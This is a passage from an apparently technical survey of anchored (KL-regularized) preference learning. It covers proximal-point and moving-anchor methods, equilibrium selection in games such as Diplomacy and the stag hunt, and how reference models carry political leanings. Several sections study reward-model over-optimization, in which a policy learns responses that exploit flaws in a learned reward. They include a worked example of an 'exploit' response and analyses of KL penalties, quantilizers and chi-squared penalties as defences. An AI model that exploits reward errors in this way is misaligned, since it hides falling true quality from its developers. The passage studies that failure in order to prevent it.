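Using each round's policy as the reference for the next is called a proximal-point method in optimization. With one player, it is equivalent to shrinking β, because each round multiplies the odds between two responses by the same factor. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. If raters prefer A 60% of the time and the initial reference model gives A 10% of the time, A becomes the more likely response in the sixth round at β = 1.

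With two players, the rounds don't combine as simply, because each player's payoffs change with the other's policy. The table applies the method to the earlier worked example, in which both players choose their first action 40% of the time at the Nash equilibrium. The first anchor is uniform, and β stays at 1 throughout. The KL column is the sum of both players' divergences from the Nash policies to the current ones.

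| Round | Row, first action | Column, first action | KL from Nash | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0403 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.0160 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.0066 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.0027 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.0005 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.398 | <0.0001 | 0.004 |

The first round gives the ordinary regularized equilibrium. The column player's probability then drops to 0.354 before returning to 0.4, but the combined divergence falls in every round. With the original anchor, a developer would need a β of about 0.012 to match the exploitability reached in round 10.

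The divergence falls for a reason that applies to every zero-sum game. Write ρ for the two players' anchors, z for the solution of the current round, and z\* for any Nash equilibrium of the intended game. By the soft-response formula, log(z/ρ) equals each action's payoff divided by β, plus a constant. Substituting this into the divergences gives

KL(z\*‖ρ) − KL(z\*‖z) − KL(z‖ρ) = [u(z₁\*, z₂) − u(z₁, z₂\*)]/β

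where u is the first player's average payoff. The first player's Nash policy guarantees at least the value of the game, and the second player's Nash policy concedes at most that value, so the right-hand side can't be negative. Each round therefore reduces the divergence from z\* by at least KL(z‖ρ), the distance the policies moved. They stop moving only when the soft response equals the anchor. All the actions that the anchor uses then have equal payoffs, so if it uses every action, neither player can gain by switching.

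*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the inequality for a broad family of distance measures. It also shows that the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium if some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability.

### Results in games

The best-known use of a moving anchor is DeepNash, a program that learned Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identities of their opponent's pieces. Its learning algorithm, Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), subtracts the penalty from the reward, trains until the policies settle, and then resets the anchor. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Pérolat et al., 2022) reports that repeating this cycle led to an approximate Nash equilibrium. DeepNash reached human expert level without searching ahead during play.

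Yu and colleagues suspected that R-NaD's weak results on other benchmarks came from its update rule, not its moving anchor. Their algorithm, NashPG, uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and resets the anchor after a set number of updates. They tested it on seven games, with 25 anchors in all but the smallest. It usually ended up less exploitable than magnetic mirror descent with a fixed anchor. In direct matches at no-limit Texas hold'em, its average payoff against the fixed-anchor method was 0.111, with a standard deviation of 0.023 across runs. At Liar's Dice and Battleship, the results were too close to tell which method was better.

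NashPG beat R-NaD by more than 0.1 on average in all three games. Giving R-NaD the PPO update removed much of its disadvantage in the larger games, which supports the suspicion that the update rule explains part of the gap. NashPG itself has no proof of convergence, because it solves each round only approximately and measures the penalty in a way that the theorem doesn't cover.

In the experiments on two small poker games, all three methods did worst when β was very small or very large. A large β moved the solution away from the Nash equilibrium when the anchor was fixed, but with a moving anchor it mainly slowed progress, because each round changed the policies less.

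### Results in language models

*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) applies the same three steps to the preference game. Its first test used three responses with cyclic preferences, where b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% and a beats c 80%. The only equilibrium chooses a 4/11 of the time, b 3/11 and c 4/11. From a starting policy of 20% a, 50% b and 30% c, COMAL reached this equilibrium, while repeated rounds of DPO cycled between extreme policies. A method with a fixed anchor settled on a different policy. Keeping the starting policy as the anchor at β = 0.1, for instance, would give 27% a, 28% b and 45% c.

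Their convergence theorem assumes that the equilibrium gives some probability to every response the initial model can produce. It therefore doesn't cover prompts where one response beats all the others, because the equilibrium then gives only that response. The method can still work there. In the 60/40 example with a 10/90 anchor, each round at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds on A by about 2.7. A's probability rises from 10% to 23%, 45% and 69% in the first three rounds, and reaches 94% in the fifth.

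Liu and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. COMAL's best version beat the best versions from two fixed-anchor runs in 51.3% and 55.2% of comparisons. The first margin could be due to chance, since the prompts came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark with only 805 of them. The preference model used in training also judged the results. When the researchers moved the anchor, they also raised another regularization setting from 0.002 to 0.01, so the anchor may not explain the whole difference. The trend during training is somewhat better evidence, since COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass through the training prompts, by which time the fixed-anchor runs were getting worse.

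Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, replace both the anchor and the opponent with the current policy at regular intervals. They trained a two-billion-parameter model to answer more safely, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the starting model's. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after the first round, 69.9% after the second and 79.5% after the third, while the share it lost fell from 21.7% to 9.6%. These gains also reflect additional training on new prompts. A separate run that kept the original anchor throughout did clearly worse, which is more direct evidence for moving the anchor.

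Neither group trained a challenger to beat its finished language model, so their win rates don't measure exploitability. A high win rate against one model can be misleading, as Munos and colleagues showed in their summarization experiment.

A developer can also add a moving anchor while keeping the original one. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) penalizes distance from the reference model and, separately, from a recent version of the policy. The second penalty disappears at the solution, where the policy and its recent version are the same, so it steadies training without changing the target, which remains the regularized equilibrium. A model trained with both penalties beat one trained without the second in 56.3% of comparisons.

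So a developer who needs a regularizer only for convergence doesn't have to accept its effect on the solution. Anyone who keeps the original anchor needs a reason other than convergence, such as distrust of the preference model.

### How the anchor breaks ties

Even a vanishing regularizer influences the choice among equally good options. As β goes to zero, a single agent's policy chooses only among the best options, in the same relative proportions as the anchor, as in the earlier example with three correct answers.

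The same thing happens when a vote is tied. If exactly half of raters prefer A to B, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium of the preference game, and the anchored policy equals the anchor at any β. If the anchor gives A 90% and B 10%, raters who prefer A would get their preferred response nine times as often as those who prefer B. If B instead had a 51% majority, the probability of A would go to zero as β does, but B would become the more likely response only when β is below about 0.005.

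In zero-sum games, the equation used for the moving anchor also identifies the limit as β shrinks. Its right-hand side is never negative, so KL(z‖ρ) ≤ KL(z\*‖ρ), and the regularized solution z is at least as close to the anchor ρ as any Nash equilibrium z\* is. As β goes to zero, z approaches a Nash equilibrium, which must therefore be the one closest to the anchor. This equilibrium is unique because any mixture of two equilibrium policies is also an equilibrium policy, and KL divergence is strictly convex.

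For example, suppose one player in matching pennies can also sit out, in which case both players get 0. The opponent has to play 50/50 at equilibrium, but the first player can sit out as often as they like, as long as they choose heads and tails equally often. If their anchor is 50% heads, 10% tails and 40% sitting out, the closest equilibrium is 26% heads, 26% tails and 47% sitting out. If their anchor is uniform, the closest equilibrium is a third for each action.

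In this game, moving the anchor leads to the same equilibrium as weakening the regularizer. The payoffs of heads and tails always sum to zero, so no round changes the ratio of P(heads) × P(tails) to P(sitting out)². This ratio and the requirement that heads and tails be equally likely determine the final policy. In other games the two methods can lead to different equilibria, because actions that the opponent later abandons still affect the early rounds.

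### Choosing an equilibrium on purpose

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tests whether one can use the anchor to select a particular equilibrium in five small zero-sum games whose equilibria are all known. One is three-card Kuhn poker. At equilibrium, the first player can bluff with the lowest card with any probability from 0 to 1/3, as long as they adjust the rest of their play to match.

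Leal chose a target equilibrium in each game, used it as the first anchor, and then moved the anchor during training in the usual way. The final probabilities differed from the targets by 0.007 on average, and the median exploitability was about 0.00005. The policy's starting point made no difference. A policy that started at a bluffing probability of 0.05 with an anchor at 0.30 ended at 0.300, and one with the two values swapped ended at 0.050.

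He also tried 75 fixed anchors that weren't equilibria, to test whether the policy would end up near the equilibrium closest to the anchor in KL. For games with several moves, he weighted each decision by how often play reaches it. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.969, where a perfect match would give 1, and the average error was 0.012. The closest-equilibrium rule is therefore a good approximation at the β he used, although the slope was reliably below 1.

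Part of the error disappears as the regularizer's weight, β, goes to zero. For example, in Kuhn poker with a uniform anchor, the policy bluffed 18.3% of the time instead of the predicted 20.1%. In *The Curvature Shadow* (2026), Leal traces this gap to a tiny shortfall in entropy, which changes the bluffing probability a lot because many nearby equilibria have almost the same entropy.

Other failures were more serious. In one game, targets near the upper end of the range produced a different equilibrium. For example, a run with a target of 0.32 ended at 0.186. Exploitability was almost zero in these runs, so it did not reveal that the policy had missed its target. With larger training steps, some runs also ended at scattered points, all close to equilibrium.

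Fixed anchors outside the set of equilibria left the policies with an exploitability of 0.08 to 0.25. In Kuhn poker, lowering β from 2 to 0.35 reduced exploitability from 0.25 to 0.085, but at β = 0.25 training became unstable and exploitability rose to 0.195. In theory, exploitability should approach zero as β does, so the remaining exploitability is due to the difficulty of solving the game at a small β.

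These games have at most 12 decision points, and Leal computed all payoffs exactly instead of estimating them from play. He tested the closest-equilibrium rule but didn't prove it for games with several moves. He compares his method to choosing a reference model in RLHF to select among policies with equal reward, but he didn't test it on language models.

In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy guarantees the same value, so the choice among them can't affect the payoff against a perfect opponent. As Leal points out in *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026), the choice can matter against opponents who make mistakes, because some equilibrium policies exploit those mistakes better than others.

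### A stag hunt

When players have interests in common, the choice of equilibrium can affect everyone's welfare. In a stag hunt, two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, but both players are better off hunting stag together.

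Suppose both players have the same anchor, which chooses stag with probability a. If the other player hunts stag with probability p, stag is worth 4p and hare is worth 3, so the regularized equilibrium satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(a/(1 − a)) + (4p − 3)/β

The table shows how the solution changes as β decreases to zero from a very large value, at which the players copy the anchor. It does this for a uniform anchor and for one that chooses stag 90% of the time.

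| β | Stag, uniform anchor | Average payoff | Stag, 90% anchor | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 2.50 | 90% | 3.54 |
| 4 | 42% | 2.45 | 91% | 3.60 |
| 2 | 28% | 2.47 | 93% | 3.66 |
| 1 | 6% | 2.84 | 95% | 3.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 2.99 | 98% | 3.92 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 3.00 | 100% | 4.00 |

The payoffs are the same in both cases, and in the limit neither player can gain by switching. But each player scores 1 point less with the uniform anchor than with the other one. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player hunts stag more than 75% of the time. If the anchor is above this threshold, each player's soft response makes stag more likely, which encourages the other to hunt stag too. Below it, the same feedback leads to hare. Moving the anchor at β = 1 gives the same two outcomes, although the convergence proof for zero-sum games doesn't apply here.

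This agrees with known results on quantal response equilibria in economics. McKelvey and Palfrey used the path that starts from uniform play at a large β to select among Nash equilibria. In a symmetric game like this one, the path leads to the action that does better against an opponent who plays 50/50, which economists call the risk-dominant choice. Here that action is hare, which earns 3 on average, while stag earns 2. With another anchor, the path leads to whichever action does better against an opponent who plays the anchor policy.

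The rule is less simple when the players have different payoffs. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, a seminar abstract, announces a result that identifies the selected equilibrium in two-player, two-action coordination games. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) adds a regularizer specifically to select an equilibrium. In the games it studies, a single function tracks every player's incentives, and the regularizer gives that function a unique maximum, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

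The solution a developer reaches also depends on where β starts. Below β ≈ 0.28, the stag hunt with a uniform anchor has additional solutions, including one at β = 0.25 where both players hunt stag about 97% of the time. A developer who starts training at β = 0.25 might find this solution, but one who starts with a large β and lowers it gradually will end up with both players hunting hare.

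## When does the anchor bring a policy closer to what people wanted?

If the written objective is exactly what the developer intended, an anchor may help training but can't improve the solution. But the objective usually leaves something out. A reward model reflects a limited number of comparisons, and self-play gives a program no information about the people it will later play with. If the anchor supplies what is missing, the anchored policy may be closer to what the developer intended than the exact solution is. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Diplomacy, where researchers tested programs with and without an anchor against people.

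### Self-play alone

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. They often need another player's unit to support an attack, and support only works if the two orders match exactly. The programs described here play the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and can propose an alliance only through their moves. If nobody wins, players share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres they hold. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% of the points each.

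*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, a program that learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, one DORA against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, averaged only 11%. One SearchBot against six DORAs averaged 1.1%. A single DORA did poorly even against six from a separate training run, averaging 7.5%, or 3.2% with the runs swapped.

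More computing power wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. With seven players, an equilibrium policy doesn't have the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games. It is a best reply only if the other six players play their parts in the same equilibrium.

### Anchoring to human play

The program in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts with a policy that imitates human players. On each turn, it samples up to 30 likely actions per player from this policy and estimates how good the resulting positions are. It then computes an approximate equilibrium in which every player incurs a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy.

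At β = 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, but scored 1.4 times as much in games against the imitation policy. With a milder penalty, β = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human orders, even though the penalty was expected to lower the score.

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues combined a human anchor with a standard search method that has a similar penalty built in. Adding search raised the accuracy of predicting moves by chess players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. With some settings, the resulting policy predicted human moves better than the imitation policy and won more than 90% of games against it. Imitation alone captures people's planning poorly, so the payoff and the anchor each added information about how people play.

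*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the penalty to self-play training and kept the same human anchor throughout. Its program, Diplodocus, allows for players who follow human habits to different degrees. When it computes an equilibrium during a game, it usually draws each player's β from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It then chooses its own action with β = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01.

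The researchers tested four programs in a 200-game tournament, with one program and six people in each game. Each program played 50 games. Two were versions of Diplodocus trained with different β values. The third was DORA, and the fourth was BRBot, which had learned a best reply to the imitation policy. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that each game included a program but not which player it was, and they received an hourly wage, which reduced the incentive to collude. The ranks below cover the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the margins are standard errors.

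| Participant | Rank | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-rated human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The evidence that human data helped is stronger, because the 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors. In a larger set of games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, with standard errors of about 1%. A program that started from the human policy but trained without a penalty averaged only 15%. Starting from human play was not enough, because training moved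 the policy away from it.

Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak".

Diplodocus chooses most of its own actions with a β close to zero, so the anchor mainly serves as a model of the other players. In the anchored preference game, penalizing the opponent for moving away from the anchor made the policy easier to beat, because the challengers did not tend to stay near it. Real Diplomacy players do, so whether the penalty helps or harms depends on whether it describes the other players correctly.

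### Why conventions matter

A convention, such as driving on the right, is one of several possible equilibria, and the payoffs don't show which one a group has adopted. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained ten agents to reach their goals in a simulated traffic grid. Different runs settled on different sides of the road. The agents did well with partners from their own run and worse with partners from a run that had settled on the other side.

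The agents then earned rewards for agreeing with a few recorded actions from the group they would later join. The recordings were too few to learn a good policy by imitation alone, but enough to steer self-play towards the group's convention.

An example shows why so little data can be enough. Two drivers meet, and each gets 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Suppose people keep right 90% of the time. Self-play without human data is equally likely to settle on either side, so across many runs it averages 0.5 when paired with people. Suppose the developer instead watches three drivers and uses the majority's side to select the equilibrium. This picks the correct side 97% of the time, for an average of 0.88. Copying people's 90/10 split would earn only 0.82, because it also copies their mistakes.

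The data is needed only to select the convention, and a permanent pull towards the data can do harm. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of five agents who each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent who makes the same choice. Forcing one agent to choose A creates a new equilibrium in which the other four choose B. They suggest reducing the weight on the data to zero during training, though a constant weight caused no visible trouble in their experiments.

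### Over-optimizing a reward model

A language model that answers one person at a time has less need to coordinate with other players. The usual problem with its written objective is errors in the reward model. Over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They treated its scores, which they called gold, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, and optimized policies against the smaller models. As the policies moved away from the starting model, the gold score first rose and then fell.

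Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score was close to

d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Under the first formula, all the improvement is gone when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and under the second, when it reaches about 7.4 times that value. A policy that stops near the peak is therefore better by the gold standard than one that continues to maximize the learned reward.

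The results from Gao and colleagues support staying close to the starting model, but not the KL penalty in particular. In their reinforcement learning runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, with or without a penalty. They liken the penalty's effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. Correcting for a preference for long answers didn't remove the problem.

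How far a policy can safely move depends on how much the raters have taught the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the limit on KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt, the average improvement is at most

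σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Two things limit how much the policy can improve. A policy within K nats of the anchor can't raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by more than σ√(2K), where σ is the quantity's standard deviation under the anchor. Also, M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so they can't help the policy find anything better than the best relevant response among those. If every response is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%.

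Experiments to test this used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew almost exactly in line with √log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about equally well, but both fitted far better than M or √M. Weighting sampled responses by the formula for the anchored policy, instead of using best-of-n, gave similar results. Tests with human preferences and actual policy training were left to future work.

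Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pM), which also suggests a value for β. If the learned reward is normally distributed under the anchor with standard deviation σ, the anchored policy's divergence from the anchor is σ²/(2β²). Setting this equal to log M gives β = σ/√(2 log M), which is about 0.28σ for 600 comparisons and 0.20σ for 300,000. This β shrinks as raters provide more comparisons, so it reflects how much the developer has learned from them.

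### Quantilizers

Limiting the average divergence doesn't prevent a policy from making a particular harmful response much more common. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that does, called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a program that tries to make money on the stock market without considering whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by score, takes the best fraction q under a trusted distribution, and samples from that fraction instead of choosing the action with the highest score.

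The guarantee follows from the definition. Sampling from a fraction q can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q:

π(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q

Let c(y) be a cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding over all actions gives

E_π[c] ≤ E_ref[c]/q

A quantilizer with q = 10% causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as the trusted distribution, even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is. This limit is reassuring when the trusted distribution rarely causes serious harm.

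Suppose a reference model gives a plain answer about 90% of the time and a good answer 10% of the time. Once in a million responses, it produces a text that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The learned rewards for these three responses are 0, 1 and 10, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1,000.

| Policy | Good answer | Exploit | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.099 |
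| Reward alone | 0% | 100% | −1,000 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 22.8% | 1.8% | −18.2 |
| KL penalty, best β (about 4.2) | 12.4% | 0.001% | 0.113 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.990 |

At β = 1, the KL-penalized policy is closer to the reference model than the quantilizer is (a divergence of 0.24 against 2.30), yet it produces the exploit more than a thousand times as often. The penalty lets the weight of a good answer grow by a factor of exp(1/β) and that of the exploit by exp(10/β), the tenth power of that factor. Any β low enough to make good answers common therefore makes the exploit even more common.

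The choice of q matters less in this example, where the true average is 0.198 at q = 50% and 0.90 at q = 1%. But the guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution, and it weakens over a series of decisions. Quantilizing ten successive actions with q = 10% could multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by ten billion, whereas quantilizing the whole sequence at once multiplies it by at most ten.

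Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because the chance that a response appears among n samples is at most n times its original probability. When n is in the thousands, this bound still allows a lot of harm, so it is consistent with the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues saw.

### When reward errors are extreme

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high rewards with almost no divergence from the anchor, yet are no more useful than it.

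Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy copies the anchor except once in 100,000 responses, when it gives a response with an error above a million. This adds at least 10 to its average reward but only about 0.0003 nats to its divergence from the anchor. If the chance of an error above t were e^−t instead, the same change would add about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They found mostly light-tailed scores in two open reward models. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward but add more than 13 nats of divergence, so the text wouldn't provide an easy way around the penalty.

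Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall because the reward's errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore eventually brings average quality back to where it started.

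Quantilizers can have the same problem, since choosing the top-scoring fraction q of responses amounts to selecting those above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, average quality returns to the anchor's level as q shrinks. The guarantee against harm still holds for any given q.

### A chi-squared penalty

A developer can also replace KL with a penalty that rises faster when the policy makes a rare response common. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared change in relative probability:

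χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty alone lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). With the combined penalty, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

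In the example with the exploit, a chi-squared penalty alone at β = 0.1 gives a true average of 0.90, close to the quantilizer's 0.99. It also helps against some heavy-tailed errors. The policy that gave an extreme response once in 100,000 times had a KL divergence of 0.0003, but its chi-squared divergence is about 50 million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can't raise the average error by more than the square root of 2χ² times the error's variance under the anchor. This protection disappears if the variance is infinite.

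Huang and colleagues study offline training, where the developer can't collect more comparisons during training. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). The number of comparisons it needs to do nearly as well as a given policy is proportional to that policy's coverage coefficient, the average of π/π_ref under π. For a policy that samples only from the best 1% of the anchor's responses, the coefficient is 100. Methods such as DPO may need enough data to cover every policy they could learn, including bad ones that the comparisons barely cover.

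This guarantee requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the ideal β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. There is also a proof that no method can offer the same guarantee for preference games in general, though a self-play version of the original method has a weaker one.

### When closeness is evidence

In Diplomacy, the score was exact and the anchor still helped, because it contained information about other people that the rules don't provide. The researchers could check this information by predicting moves in games held out of training, and then by playing against people. It was strictly evidence about what people do, but it was relevant because the developers wanted a program that plays well with people.

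The risk of over-optimization is a different reason to stay near the anchor, and it weakens as the reward model improves. The anchor's ordinary behaviour is evidence that its common responses rarely cause serious harm, but not of which of two common responses people prefer, so it doesn't justify favouring one just because the anchor gives it nine times as often.

A developer can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the anchor would still help if the reward model predicted the raters' answers perfectly. In the story-writing experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, it would, because the raters judged only style and the anchor supplied coherence. If the raters had judged the whole text, a perfect reward model would have accounted for coherence too. So whether the anchor adds evidence about what people want depends partly on what the developer asked the raters to judge.

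## Whose preferences does the reference model carry?

The reference model is usually an earlier checkpoint of the model being trained. Developers first pretrain a network to predict text, mostly from the web, often finishing on a smaller, more carefully filtered collection. They then train it on example prompts and answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and choose a checkpoint as the reference model. Each of these steps affects the probabilities in the KL penalty, but only some involve anyone's view of how a model should answer.

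### From web text to a checkpoint

Many of the people who wrote the pretraining text were expressing opinions, but their influence on the network depends on how much they wrote. Someone who posts a thousand comments has far more influence than someone who posts one, and someone who posts nothing has none. The writers also weren't saying what a model should tell somebody else.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The table shows the results for OLMo 3, the only one of the three with public data for every stage shown.

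| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Filtered text for the end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Demonstrations (SFT) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Comparisons (DPO) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones in the pretraining data of the other two models, by 2.27 to 1 and 2.55 to 1. The labelling method missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in both validation sets, so the true ratios may be higher.

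Identifiable people decide how to filter the text, so filtering expresses a preference, but usually one about the text's quality. In OLMo 3, the filtered text had almost the same political balance as the rest. The demonstrations had a very different balance, although few of them were political.

Ceron and colleagues then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements, using 72 versions of each prompt and 30 samples per version. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated at 0.88 with those in their training data. Most base models, which have had only pretraining, already showed this pattern. A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the training data caused the stances, but fine-tuning alone can't easily explain them.

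Demonstrations come closest to expressing a preference about answers, at least when a person writes them to show what a good answer looks like. But another model often writes them.

### Tracing opinions through training

Early studies mostly measured finished models, as Santurkar and colleagues did in 2023 when they compared language models with US opinion polls. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through fine-tuning. At regular checkpoints, they asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o classified every answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

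Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. Each shift was toward the majority stance in the training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

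The chatbot in WildChat was GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A developer who uses a WildChat-trained model as the anchor therefore indirectly inherits decisions that OpenAI made about a different product. This is compatible with the findings on pretraining data, because Bhatia and colleagues didn't study pretraining, and much of what SFT changed was how often the model took a side at all.

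Preference training on two popular datasets had a smaller effect, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as minimal. That description seems too strong for some topics. On climate change, PPO raised support by 0.20, and SimPO, a method without a reference model, raised it by 0.27. Both increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

The researchers suspected that preference training did little because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style. To test this, they generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answer was always the preferred one, DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53, while PPO left it unchanged.

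Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty and report that a smaller β let the policy move further from the reference model. But DPO uses the same reference model and in theory has the same optimum. The labels may explain part of the difference in stability. If one side wins every comparison, a larger score gap always fits the data better, so DPO can keep moving away from the reference model throughout training. Bhatia and colleagues also report that a smaller β kept DPO closer to the reference model, the reverse of what the formula predicts, possibly because β also scales DPO's early updates, so a run with a small β may stop before it has moved far.

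In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly controlled the mix of opinions in the training data. They took survey questions that the majorities of two groups answer differently, including 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans. They then built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three base models using five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt.

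On questions covered in training, all five sequences produced models that leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. The effect was weakest when GRPO came last, and weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The main score counted only each model's most probable answer, which exaggerates any lean, but the pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities.

Another experiment tested whether further training could undo an opinion, using eleven Llama checkpoints whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mix brought every checkpoint to an even split. DPO on a balanced mix left them close to where they started, and the most extreme ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

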